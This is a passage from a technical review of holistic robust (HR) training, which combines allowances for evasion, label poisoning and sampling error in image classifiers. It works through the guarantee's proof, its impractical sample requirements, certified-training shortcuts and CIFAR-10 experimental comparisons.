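Computed separately, the allowances for evasion, poisoning and statistical error are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.22. Adding all three to the average loss of 0.50 gives a bound of 1.51, which is too low because the ambiguity set contains a distribution with an average loss of 1.70.

Most of the difference comes from the sampling step, which adds 0.22 when applied to the clean losses but 0.42 when applied after the corruption step. For small r, the amount it adds is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the losses. Perturbing the examples and replacing the lowest loss with 4.0 raises the standard deviation from 0.55 to 1.18.

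The worst distribution corresponds to a concrete scenario. Suppose almost 20% of the population consists of very hard examples with a loss of 4.0. By bad luck, they make up only 10% of the clean sample, and the poisoner then replaces all of them with easy examples, so the trainer sees none. Neither separate margin covers this case, because the allowance for poisoning assumes that the clean sample was representative, and the allowance for statistical error assumes that the observed sample is clean.

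The margins can also overlap. Evasion and poisoning together add 0.78 rather than 0.79, because perturbing an example adds nothing if the corruption step replaces it. If the evader could raise every loss to M, the other two allowances would add nothing.

The HR set allows for a poisoner who looks at the sample before choosing what to falsify. Bennouna and Van Parys also consider a weaker poisoner, who contaminates the source before the sample is drawn, so that each example is false with probability at most α. For this case they reverse the two steps. With the ten examples, the reversed order gives a bound of 1.57, because the highest-loss point gets a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.20. Their guarantee for the reversed version is weaker, however, because it holds only in the limit of large samples and for a single decision fixed in advance.

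Combining training procedures is no easier than adding margins. For example, trimming discards high-loss examples, so trimming first removes many of the examples to which KL DRO would give extra weight.

Bennouna and colleagues also tested a combination of Deep Partition Aggregation and PGD training on CIFAR-10, using PGD to train the network for each part. They split at most 12,500 training images, a tenth of which had false labels, among the networks and perturbed the test images with PGD. The combination misclassified 45.2% of the perturbed images, compared with 40.6% for a single network trained with PGD and 36.6% for one trained with the HR loss.

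Bennouna and colleagues attribute this to negative interactions between the defences. The most likely one is a shortage of data, because partitioning leaves each network with fewer images and adversarial training already needs more than ordinary training. Even with five parts, the fewest they tried, each network had at most 2,500 images. The comparison also somewhat favoured the HR method, which could switch off any allowance that did not help on validation data. The combined method had to divide the data into at least five parts, even when a single network would have done better.

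## The guarantee: proof, tightness and the sample it needs

The HR loss bounds the attacked test loss whenever its ambiguity set contains D_test. Bennouna and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains D_test, for any sample size. The limit depends on the number of small balls needed to cover the space of possible examples, and that number is enormous for images.

### The theorem

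Let α₀ be the share of the training examples that the poisoner really falsifies, and N₀ the set of perturbations that the evader really uses. The trainer picks a margin δ above zero and then chooses α and N to satisfy two conditions:

- α is at least α₀ + δ.
- N contains every perturbation in N₀ followed by any further movement of length up to δ.

For every n, it then holds that

Pr( L_test(θ) ≤ L_HR(θ) for all θ ) ≥ 1 − (4/δ)^m × e^(−rn)

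where m is the covering number, the fewest balls of radius δ that together contain every possible example. The balls play the same part as the cells in the earlier correction to the KL ball. Examples with different labels count as more than δ apart, so the extra movement never changes a label.

The margins can be large. If the poisoner falsifies a tenth of the data, the evader changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 (0.031), and δ = 0.05, then α must be at least 0.15 and the radius of N at least 0.081, or almost 21/255. The theorem uses the same δ for the share of data and the distance, but a trainer who wants different margins can change the unit of distance.

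Neither margin can be zero. Bennouna and colleagues set α to zero in their experiments on robust overfitting and used the same ε for training and for the test attack, so the theorem does not apply to the networks they trained.

The paper's main text gives the probability as 1 − e^(−rn + O(1)). The O(1) term is m × log(4/δ), which does not grow with n but can be far larger than rn for any sample that anyone could collect.

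The theorem also assumes that the clean examples are independent and come from a closed and bounded set, and that the loss is bounded. It assumes nothing about the number of parameters, so the probability is the same for a network of any size.

### The proof as a chain

The proof connects D_n to D_test in four steps. It passes through the clean sample C_n, a slightly shifted version of that sample called D′, and the clean distribution D.

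| Step | What happens | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| D_n to C_n | The original examples replace the false ones | A share α₀ of the mass changes |
| C_n to D′ | The mass of the sample shifts slightly | All but a share δ moves no farther than δ |
| D′ to D | The weights change to those of the population | KL(D′, D) ≤ r |
| D to D_test | The evader perturbs new examples | Every example moves within N₀ |

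The first and last steps are always possible. Only the middle two depend on chance, and they involve the data but not the network. If a suitable D′ exists, the bound holds for every θ and every response the evader could make to that θ, so the number of parameters does not matter.

Bennouna and colleagues use two results from Dembo and Zeitouni's textbook to bound the chance that no suitable D′ exists. Here, a misleading sample is one for which no distribution within the limits of the second step has a KL divergence from D of at most r. The misleading samples fall into groups, each of which fits in a Lévy–Prokhorov ball of radius δ around one of its members. Every distribution in such a ball has a KL divergence from D greater than r, since otherwise it would be a suitable D′ for the member at the centre. The chance that the clean sample lands in any given group is therefore at most e^(−rn),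 by the same kind of calculation as for the cats and dogs.

The number of groups is at most (4/δ)^m, roughly because a distribution over m balls consists of m shares, and rounding each share to one of about 4/δ values is accurate enough. Adding up the chance of failure for each group gives the failure probability in the theorem.

The chain still has to fit the definition of the HR set, which allows one corruption step followed by one sampling step, but in the chain the evader's perturbations come after the change of weights. Bennouna and colleagues put both orders into the KL formula and prove that the worst loss is the same whether evasion comes before or after reweighting.

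The certificate needs only half of that result, and that half has a shorter argument. Suppose we also apply to D′ the perturbations that turn D into D_test. Applying the same perturbations to both distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them, so it stays at most r. The evader's step now comes before the change of weights.

All the movements are then adjacent and combine into one. In the worst case the shares add up, so at most α₀ + δ of the mass moves farther than permitted, and the rest moves by at most δ plus a perturbation in N₀. The two margins ensure that α and N cover these totals, so D_test belongs to the HR set.

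### Why no smaller formula has the same guarantee

Bennouna and colleagues prove that no formula computed from the network and the training data can give a smaller upper bound than the HR loss and be equally reliable. If a formula gives a lower value for even one network and one training sample, then there is a clean distribution, with a poisoner and an evader inside their limits, for which it underestimates the attacked test loss with a probability that falls more slowly than e^(−rn). The proof requires a continuous loss, positive α and r, and an N that allows small perturbations in every direction.

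The proof constructs this distribution from the worst one in the HR set. In the worked example with ten losses, the HR loss is 1.70, while adding the separate margins for evasion, poisoning and statistical error gives 1.51. Lowering r from 0.05 to 0.02 reduces the HR loss to 1.54, still above 1.51. In the worst distribution for r = 0.02, about 16% of the population consists of very hard examples with a loss of 4.0.

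Suppose that distribution is the true one. As before, an unlucky sample and poisoning can together leave the trainer with no hard examples, so that it sees exactly the ten losses in the example. The separate margins then give a bound of 1.51, which is below the attacked test loss of 1.54. Ignoring factors that change slowly with n, the probability of such a sample is e^(−0.02n). For n = 500, that is about one in 22,000, whereas e^(−0.05n) is about one in 72 billion.

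The result concerns the worst case and the rate at which failures become rare, so the HR loss can still be well above the real test loss. If nobody had attacked the ten examples and the sample were representative, the true loss would be 0.50, but the bound would still be 1.70. A trainer who knows, for example, a limit on the clean data's variance may also be able to justify a smaller bound.

### How large the sample has to be

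Neither Bennouna and colleagues nor later work on the same kind of bound puts numbers into the theorem. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 training images, so with r = 0.1, e^(−rn) is e^(−5,000). With δ = 0.05, 4/δ is 80, so each of the m balls in the cover multiplies the bound on the failure probability by 80. The bound is 1.1% at m = 1,140 and 90% at m = 1,141. At m = 1,142 it is above 100%, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

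For data with very few features, 1,140 balls are enough. Suppose there are two classes, every feature lies between 0 and 1, and distance is the largest change in any feature. A ball of radius 0.05 then covers a length of 0.1 in each feature, so each feature needs ten intervals. The next table gives the smallest r for which 50,000 examples guarantee the bound with 95% probability. The last column gives the certified error rate, at α = 0.05, of a network that makes no mistakes on its training data under attack. All of this α is margin, so none of it covers actual poisoning.

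| Features | Covering number m | Smallest r | Certified error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0018 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 200 | 0.018 | 10.2% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.18 | 27.8% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 1.75 | 87.1% |

With two features, the theorem certifies an error rate of about 10% regardless of the network's size, but with four, the certified error rate is worse than random guessing.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If every combination of values between 0 and 1 is possible, m is at least 10^3,072. With Euclidean distance, m is even larger, because a Euclidean ball fits inside the cube of the same radius.

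*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* answers the objection by pointing out that most of these combinations are meaningless noise. The paper proves a bound of the same form for a loss based on Wasserstein distance, and it states explicitly that r must exceed m × log(4/δ)/n. It argues that m is not excessively large in practice, because real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. It cites estimates that this number of directions, called the intrinsic dimension, is about 13 for MNIST, 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

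The reply is right that the relevant dimension is the intrinsic one, because the covering argument concerns only clean examples and noise images that never occur need not be covered. But 26 dimensions are still far too many. In 26 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has 20^26 times the volume of a ball of radius 0.05, so covering it takes at least 20^26 small balls, or about 7 × 10^33. With r = 0.1, the condition then requires about 3 × 10^35 training images. For MNIST, with 13 dimensions, it requires about 4 × 10^18. These figures are probably underestimates, because they assume a radius of 1, while Sinha and colleagues give the average Euclidean length of an MNIST image as 9.21. For the cover to stay below 1,140 balls, a set of radius 1 can have at most two dimensions.

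The Wasserstein version of the bound needs even smaller balls. Their radius is (b / (D + 1))^p, where b is the extra attack budget, D is the diameter of the set and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. With b = 0.05, D = 2 and p = 2, the radius is about 0.0003, and a 26-dimensional set needs at least 10^92 balls.

Raising r does not help much. For a ten-class network that makes no errors on the attacked training data, with α = 0.05, r = 2 already gives a certified error rate of 90%, the same as random guessing. This r would allow about 22,800 balls, only twenty times as many as r = 0.1.

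Larger balls don't help either. To cover a 26-dimensional ball of radius 1 with 1,140 smaller balls, each would need a radius of at least 0.76. N must include that margin, so training would have to defend against perturbations large enough to turn most images into quite different ones.

### The ambiguity set misses the test images

The covering number might be a weakness of the proof rather than of the HR loss. For images, however, one can easily show that the ambiguity set does not contain D_test.

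After the corruption step, at least 1 − α of the mass lies within N of some training example. Let p be the share of attacked test examples that also lie within N of a training example. Sorting all examples into "near" and "far" can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions. If p is below 1 − α, D_test can therefore belong to the set only if

(1 − α) × log((1 − α)/p) + α × log(α/(1 − p)) ≤ r

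p must be at least 79% when α = 0.05 and r = 0.1, and at least 49% when α = 0.2 and r = 0.2.

In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Bennouna and colleagues tried values up to 0.2 for α, r and the Euclidean radius of N. Two images at a Euclidean distance of 0.2 typically differ by less than one level out of 255 in each pixel value. Even at these maximum values, about half of the attacked test images would have to be near copies of training images with the same label.

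A set that misses D_test may still give a valid bound for a particular network, but not for every network. For example, a network that is always right within N of the training examples and always wrong elsewhere has a certified error rate of 20.6% at α = 0.05 and r = 0.1, but its error rate on attacked test images is close to 100%. The certified rate is this low because the HR loss depends only on the network's behaviour near the training examples and on its highest possible loss.

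Real networks can come close to this. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network made almost no errors on perturbed training images but misclassified 53% of the perturbed test images. Unless PGD missed many errors on the training images, the HR error rate at these settings would be little more than 20%, and the inequality would fail for that network. Certifying 53% would require an r of about 0.55.

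This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees nothing at such a small sample size. But it means that the guarantee "for all θ" is unattainable for images and large networks, and a sharper proof would not change that at these settings. The theorem still provides a guarantee for data with few dimensions, and the bound still provably becomes reliable as n grows with everything else fixed. Only experiments can show whether the inequality holds for the networks that HR training produces on images.

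### What other guarantees depend on

Bennouna and colleagues present the independence from the number of parameters as an advantage over the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, because networks often have more parameters than training examples. Sinha and colleagues' certificate adds an error term to the loss instead of multiplying the failure probability. Its general form also uses a covering number, but one that counts loss functions rather than examples. This number is the fewest networks needed so that every other network has almost the same loss as one of them on every possible example. For a network with d parameters, this gives the error term of roughly √(d/n) described earlier, which also increases with the rate at which the loss can change with θ.

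The certificate of Sinha and colleagues is therefore weak when the model has many parameters, and the HR theorem is weak when the examples have many features. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, √(d/n) is far too large to be useful, but the HR theorem gives a usable bound if the examples have only two features. For images, reducing √(d/n) to 0.1 with the same number of parameters takes a hundred million examples, ignoring constants. That is too many for most purposes, but far fewer than the 3 × 10^35 that the HR theorem needs in 26 dimensions. The comparison is rough, because the certificate of Sinha and colleagues has unknown constants and does not allow for poisoning.

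Sinha and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Lee and Raginsky, who proved similar guarantees for minimising the worst loss over a Wasserstein ball without fixing a penalty. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports that later bounds for Wasserstein DRO by Azizian and colleagues require the loss to be bounded and to change at a limited rate. The paper's own bound requires neither condition, but it does require covering the space of examples.

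The most recent of these results also counts loss functions. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, compare the lowest worst-case loss achievable on the sample with the lowest achievable on the population. For a loss between 0 and β, they prove that, in either direction,

Pr( difference ≥ 2D_n + t ) ≤ e^(−2t²n/β²)

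where D_n depends on the covering number of the loss functions and shrinks as n grows. The right-hand side is rarely a problem: with β = 1, n = 50,000 and t = 0.01, it is 0.00005. The difficulty is D_n. If the number of loss functions needed for an accuracy of ε grows as (1/ε)^d, a network with a million parameters has 2D_n ≈ 95, although its loss never exceeds 1.

The result covers a wider range of attackers than earlier results do. For example, the evader may move an image freely within a ball, or move it further at a penalty that rises with the distance outside the ball. Ordinary adversarial training is a special case in which the perturbations add nothing to the covering number. This is because if the losses of two networks differ by at most 0.1 on every example, their maximum losses under perturbation also differ by at most 0.1.

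Birrell and Shen correctly conclude that robust training does not significantly weaken the statistical bounds, but in practice adversarially trained networks overfit much more than ordinary ones. For large networks, both bounds are so far above the real generalization gaps that we can infer little from their similarity about how either kind of network will perform on new data.

Birrell and Shen report that an earlier Wasserstein bound has an error term proportional to ρ^(−(p−1)), where ρ is the radius of the ambiguity set. For p = 2 and ρ = 0.01, this factor is 100. Some other bounds have errors that don't vanish as the sample size n grows if the radius stays fixed, as it must when an attacker's budget doesn't depend on n. The error in Birrell and Shen's bound doesn't depend on the radius and vanishes as n grows.

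| Guarantee | Attacks covered | Covering number counts | Main condition on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennouna and colleagues | Evasion and poisoning | Examples | Bounded |
| *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* | Evasion | Examples | None |
| Sinha and colleagues | Evasion | Loss functions | Bounded; limited rate of change with θ for the √(d/n) form |
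| Birrell and Shen | Evasion | Loss functions | Bounded; limited rate of change with the input |

Birrell and Shen show that the sample problem converges to the population problem, and they regard such a result as more meaningful for adversarial training than a mere upper bound. The HR theorem gives only an upper bound. With r fixed, the HR loss stays above the attacked test loss by a margin that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. A trainer with more data can lower r, since the smallest valid r is roughly proportional to 1/n. With two features, it falls from 0.018 to 0.00018 when the sample grows from 50,000 examples to five million, but the allowances for α and δ remain. An upper bound is enough for a certificate, but this kind of bound doesn't show how pessimistic it is.

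All four guarantees are hard to use because they must hold for a network that depends on the sample it was trained on. For a network fixed before the sample is drawn, the term 2D_n in Birrell and Shen's inequality disappears. With 10,000 held-out examples, the true error rate under attack then exceeds the observed one by at most about 1.2 percentage points, with 95% probability, regardless of the number of pixels or parameters. The observed rate must count every held-out example that some permitted perturbation would make the network misclassify, so a PGD attack isn't enough to measure it. The bound also assumes that the held-out examples are genuine, and it rises by α if the poisoner may have falsified a share α of them.

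## Training a network with the loss, and where the guarantee is lost

Computing a network's exact HR loss from the finite problem requires the worst perturbation of every training example and the highest loss M on any possible example. Nobody can compute these exactly for a large network, so Bennouna and colleagues train on an approximation, which for such networks takes little more computation than adversarial training. Its shortcuts all push the computed loss below the true HR loss, so the result may not be a valid upper bound.

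### One update

Each update of HR training has four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. Run PGD on each example in the batch and record the loss it reaches.
3. Solve the finite problem for the weights, using the batch in place of the whole sample and the highest recorded loss in place of M.
4. Multiply each perturbed example's gradient by its weight, add them up, and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.

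Adversarial training skips the third step and gives every example the same weight.

The ten perturbed losses from the earlier worked example can serve as a batch, again with α = 0.1 and r = 0.05. The corruption step moves the weight of the easiest example (loss 0.2) to the hardest one (loss 3.0), and the sampling step then raises the hardest example's weight further, to 34% of the total. The easiest example has no weight left, and the other eight have between 7% and 10% each.

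The weights depend on θ through the losses, but the fourth step holds them fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this, just as it justifies holding the perturbations fixed in adversarial training. At the solution of the finite problem, no small permitted change in the weights raises the weighted loss to first order. If θ moves by a small amount h, the losses change in proportion to h, but readjusting the weights adds only a term proportional to h². In the batch above, the second-highest loss has a weight of 0.0995. If that weight stays fixed, raising that loss from 1.5 to 1.6 should add 0.00995 to the HR loss. Solving the problem again gives an increase of 0.0101.

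### What it costs

Bennouna and colleagues timed ordinary, PGD and HR training in minutes per pass through the training data. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and network | Ordinary | PGD | HR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.04 | 0.28 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.24 | 2.60 | 2.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 3.39 | 6.06 | 6.36 |
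| Tiny ImageNet, EfficientNet | 7.65 | 39.59 | 40.87 |

HR training took more than four times as long as PGD on MNIST but only 3% to 6% longer elsewhere. The weight problem takes one number per example, so its size depends on the batch size, not on the number of pixels or parameters. PGD and the gradient step take longer as the image and network grow, and for large networks they account for most of the training time.

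The measured overhead is less regular than this explanation suggests. It was 1.02 minutes on MNIST and 0.15 on CIFAR-10, although the two sets have similar numbers of training images. On Tiny ImageNet it was 0.30 minutes with one network and 1.28 with the other. Different batch sizes could explain these differences, since smaller batches mean more problems to solve per pass. Sorting the losses and searching for a single number gives the same answer as the general-purpose solver and could probably remove most of the overhead.

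Tuning takes much more computation. In their main comparison, Bennouna and colleagues trained 64 networks to cover every combination of four values each of α, r and ε, compared with four networks for PGD training.

### PGD underestimates the perturbed loss

The HR loss never falls when one of the perturbed losses rises, so if PGD misses the worst perturbation of some examples, the computed HR loss is too low or, at best, correct. The size of this error is hard to know, but stronger attacks give some idea of it. On one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, Le and colleagues measured an accuracy of 58.4% under a refined version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and 55.5% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack took 104 minutes and the PGD attack took five. The 55.5% is still only an upper limit on the accuracy under the worst perturbations.

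A certificate needs a number that is provably at least the perturbed loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) supplies one by passing a range of values through the network instead of a single image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds b:

new centre = W × centre + b
new radius = |W| × radius

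Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the trainer applies it to both ends of the range.

IBP is fast, but its bounds are loose. Suppose a network has one input x, which an attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1, and computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The result is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. IBP gives each ReLU a range from 0 to 1, so its bound on the sum is 2. The two ReLUs can't both equal 1, but IBP bounds them separately, without accounting for their dependence on the same x.

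Linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) sets out three cases for a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u. If u is at most zero, the output is zero. If l is at least zero, the output is z. Otherwise the output lies below the straight line

u × (z − l) / (u − l)

and above any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 (a different α from the poisoned share). In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to exactly 1, so the bound is exact. It is rarely exact in a deep network, because the gaps between lines and ReLUs accumulate.

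Bounds on a network's scores give a bound on its loss. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class scores 3 higher than the other on a clean image. The cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−3)), or 0.05. If PGD finds a perturbation that reduces the lead to 1, the worst-case loss is at least 0.31. If interval bounds show only that the lead can't fall below −1, the worst-case loss could be anywhere from 0.31 to 1.31.

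### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

The upper bounds for an ordinarily trained network are usually too loose to be useful. Certified training minimises the upper bound itself, which produces a network with tight bounds. IBP works best for this training, even though it is the looser method. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes this to IBP being easier to optimise, and notes that the tighter linear bounds are standard in tools that check finished networks. The leading checker, α-β-CROWN, won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026).

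*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that networks trained with IBP generally do far worse on clean images than conventional ones. Recent methods reduce this drop in accuracy by mixing IBP with adversarial training, but the loss they minimise is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR applies IBP only to a small box around a point found by PGD, and the worst perturbation may lie outside that box. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the IBP loss, which overestimates the worst-case loss, and the PGD loss, which underestimates it, so the average can be too high or too low.

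Kaulen and colleagues tuned the main methods automatically and compared them across the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. SABR was generally better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. Many published results came from poorly tuned networks, and recent progress was much smaller than the original papers suggested, especially for large perturbations.

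A trainer who wants to certify the HR loss can use any of these methods and compute valid bounds only after training, since the HR inequality covers every θ. For error rates, it is enough to prove that no permitted perturbation changes the network's answer on a given image. The checkers do this by branch and bound. When the bounds are inconclusive, they choose a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, split the problem into those two cases and bound each separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially, and Kaulen and colleagues say that hard instances often still cannot be solved.

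Every training image that the checker can't settle has to count as an error. Suppose PGD fools a network on 10% of its training images, but the checker can prove only 80% of the images safe. With α = 0.05 and r = 0.01, the HR error rate is 20.5% when computed from PGD, as in the earlier example, and 31.4% when computed from the proofs. Only the 31.4% is a valid upper bound on the true HR error rate. The tools also can't handle every network. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, says that until very recently these methods worked only for a narrow range of architectures.

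### The highest loss in the batch is not the highest possible loss

Replacing M with the highest loss in the batch is a more serious problem. In the batch of ten, the HR loss falls from 1.70 to 1.52 when M = 4.0 is replaced with the highest loss, 3.0. The computed value can never exceed the highest perturbed loss in the batch, however large α and r are. If a network has memorised its training set and every perturbed loss in the batch is at most 0.01, the computed HR loss is also at most 0.01. With M = 10 and α = 0.1, the true HR loss is at least 1.0. The allowances for poisoning and sampling error are needed when a network has memorised its data, but this replacement leaves them with almost no effect in that case.

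The replacement also changes how false labels affect training. The exact loss gives the extra weight α to the worst possible example, which need not be in the data, whereas the code gives it to the worst example in the batch. In a batch of 100 with α = 0.1, that example has at least eleven times its ordinary weight. If a tenth of the labels are false, nearly every batch contains some, and once the network has learned the true pattern, the worst example will usually be one with a false label. The extra weight discourages confident predictions, which may still help training, but it also pulls the network towards the false label.

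To restore the bound, the trainer would have to find M, or at least a number above it, which is very difficult for cross-entropy. Bennouna and colleagues give cross-entropy as an example of a bounded loss, but −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. The theorem still holds, because a given network with finite parameters never assigns a probability of exactly zero to any image in a bounded set, so its M is finite. But no single limit holds for all networks, and M can be very large. If there is any image on which the network gives some class a probability of e^(−20), M is at least 20 and an α of 0.1 contributes at least 2.0 to the HR loss. Interval bounds over all possible images would give a much higher figure still.

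The simplest fix is to clip the loss, replacing ℓ with the smaller of ℓ and a fixed limit B. The trainer can then use B in place of M without a search. With B = 4.6, clipping affects only examples whose correct class has a probability below 0.01. But the network stops learning from these examples because they no longer have a gradient, and some may be rare genuine ones. The bound also remains weak. At α = 0.1, the poisoning allowance alone adds 0.46 to it, and a certified loss of 0.46 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 66%. A lower B improves the certificate but makes training harder. At B = log 2, every misclassified example has the same clipped loss, so the network can't learn from any of them.

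Another repair keeps some gradient everywhere. With ten classes, the trainer can replace each probability p with 0.9p + 0.01. The loss then never exceeds 4.6, but it can't fall below 0.09 even when the network is certain and right.

### Weights for a batch instead of the sample

The remaining shortcut is to solve for the weights separately in each batch. This also lowers the loss on average, and the same reasoning applies to all the losses discussed so far. If the sample is split into equal batches, the average of the worst distributions for each batch is a permitted distribution for the whole sample, because mixing pairs of distributions in the same proportions can't increase the distance between them. The worst loss over the whole sample is therefore at least the average of the worst losses over the batches.

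For the ten examples the effect is small. Put the losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5 in one batch and 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 3.0 in the other:

| Calculation | HR loss |
|---|---|
| Whole sample, M = 4.0 | 1.70 |
| Average of two batches, M = 4.0 | 1.69 |
| Average of two batches, each with its own highest loss | 1.36 |

Nearly all of the error comes from using each batch's own highest loss.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved upper bounds on the batch error for related losses. For CVaR_s, the average over the worst share s, the error is at most a constant times B/√(sn), where n is now the batch size and the losses lie between 0 and B. With s = 0.1 and batches of 100, the bound is about 0.32B times the constant. In their experiments with linear models on digits and ImageNet, the error was negligible even with batches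 of ten.

Levy and colleagues also analysed a way to correct small-batch gradients so that, on average, they equal the gradient from large batches. The method mostly uses small batches but occasionally draws a large one, compares its gradient with the average from its two halves, and scales up the difference to make up for how rarely this happens. The corrections make the updates noisier, and they found that ordinary batches of a well-chosen size worked better in practice.

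None of these limits covers the HR loss directly. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) proves a limit of Mρ/√n for a KL ball of radius ρ, but with the arguments of the divergence reversed. Levy and colleagues also assume that the loss is convex in the parameters, which rules out neural networks, although their limit on the batch error itself applies to one fixed model at a time.

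Repairing the certificate takes little computation. After training, the trainer computes the loss of every training example once and solves a single optimization problem for the whole sample. If the perturbed losses come from sound bounds and the loss is clipped, the result is at least the true HR loss for the clipped loss, so it bounds the attacked test loss whenever the theorem applies. Changing the code cannot provide this guarantee for images, because the covering number still prevents it.

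### From loss to errors

Most users care about the error rate rather than cross-entropy. Every mistake has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 (about 0.693), so dividing a certified loss by log 2 gives an upper bound on the error rate.

The conversion is loose because it counts the loss on correctly classified images towards the error rate. A network that gives the right class a probability of 0.6 on every image makes no errors, but its loss is 0.51, which converts to an upper bound of 74% on the error rate. Certifying the error rate directly avoids this problem.

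Training on cross-entropy can still favour the wrong network. Le and colleagues show exactly when a loss ranks all classifiers in the same order as their error rates, for every dataset and every Wasserstein radius. The loss must be the error count (0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one) multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant that can differ between labels.

If the loss varies among correct answers, a network that is always right but with low confidence can have a higher loss than one that makes mistakes, as in the earlier example with ten classes. Le and colleagues prove the same result without any perturbation, so this mismatch between loss and accuracy occurs in cross-entropy training generally and also affects robust training.

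It is less clear how often this matters for real networks. The theorem covers every possible classifier, including ones that no training method would produce. Le and colleagues compared one trained network with eight others on the full CIFAR-10 test set, and pointed to one of the eight that had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the first. Their more extreme reversals, in which one network is entirely right and the other entirely wrong, each use a single image chosen to show the effect.

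The mismatch also affects the search for perturbations. Le and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Robey and colleagues that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may leave the answer correct even when another perturbation would make it wrong. With three classes, one perturbation might give the right class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each, for a loss of 0.92. Another might give the right class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, for a loss of 0.71. A perfect search for the highest loss picks the first, so the tester records a correct answer. An error rate measured with PGD can therefore be too low even when PGD finds the maximum loss.

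## What the experiments measured, and the cost in clean accuracy

The theorem behind the HR loss requires more training examples than anyone could collect for photographs, so the evidence for HR training on images comes from experiments. Bennouna and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and report that both support the same conclusions. Another group has since repeated part of the work on CIFAR-10, the harder of the two.

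### One allowance at a time

Bennouna and colleagues first tested the allowances for statistical error (r) and poisoning (α) separately. To vary the statistical error, they trained a ResNet-18 on random subsets containing 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the training images, with ten trials for each value of r. A positive r lowered the average test loss, most of all on the smallest subsets, and made the loss vary less from one subset to another. When they flipped labels at random instead, a positive α also lowered the test loss, and by more as the share of false labels grew.

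These tests measured loss, which can fall simply because a network becomes less confident. Error rates from the main comparison suggest that α, the allowance for poisoning, prevents more mistakes than r, the allowance for statistical error. After ordinary training on a quarter of the data, with a tenth of the labels flipped, a network misclassified 28.8% of unperturbed test images. Allowing only for poisoning reduced this to 25.3%, while allowing only for statistical error reduced it to 28.4%.

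### Long runs of adversarial training

The next experiment repeated the overfitting test of Rice and colleagues, with HR's allowance for poisoning switched off. It used the same attack, ten steps of PGD at 8/255, and 200 epochs of training.

| Training method | Lowest attacked test error | Attacked test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.8% | 53.9% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.0% |
| HR | 47.8% | 49.6% |
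| PGD with early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |

HR training removed about three quarters of the late rise in error. However, the early-stopped PGD network made fewer mistakes than the HR network did at either its best epoch or the end of training. Bennouna and colleagues accept that the best PGD checkpoint beats the final HR network, but defend HR by arguing that early stopping may be unstable.

They also report that HR's test loss fell throughout training, although the error rate rose by 1.8 points. Both can happen at once because cross-entropy also depends on the network's confidence. The early-stopping figures are identical to those Rice and colleagues had published, so they probably come from that paper rather than from new runs. The results have no margins of error, and differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

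### Evasion, poisoning and a small sample together

The main comparison covered five conditions, with ten trials of each. Poisoning meant flipping a tenth of the training labels at random, and a small sample meant a random quarter of the training set. The evader ran PGD for ten steps within a Euclidean radius of 0.1. Partition-and-vote here means Deep Partition Aggregation. These are the average error rates:

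| Training method | No attack | Evasion | Small sample and poisoning | Small sample and evasion | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.4% | 35.4% | 28.8% | 43.9% | 52.2% |
| KL DRO | 9.0% | 38.1% | 28.4% | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Total variation DRO | 9.8% | 40.8% | 25.3% | 43.9% | 50.6% |
| Partition-and-vote | 15.6% | 39.2% | 35.4% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| PGD | 10.6% | 20.2% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 40.6% |
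| TRADES | 13.9% | 32.8% | 32.6% | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| PGD with partition-and-vote | 18.6% | 27.8% | 37.0% | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| HR | 9.0% | 18.5% | 25.3% | 33.0% | 36.6% |

HR had or tied for the lowest error in every column. Its largest lead over the next best method was 4.0 points, over PGD, when all three problems occurred together. Even the error in HR's worst trial in that column (38.9%) was lower than PGD's average, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

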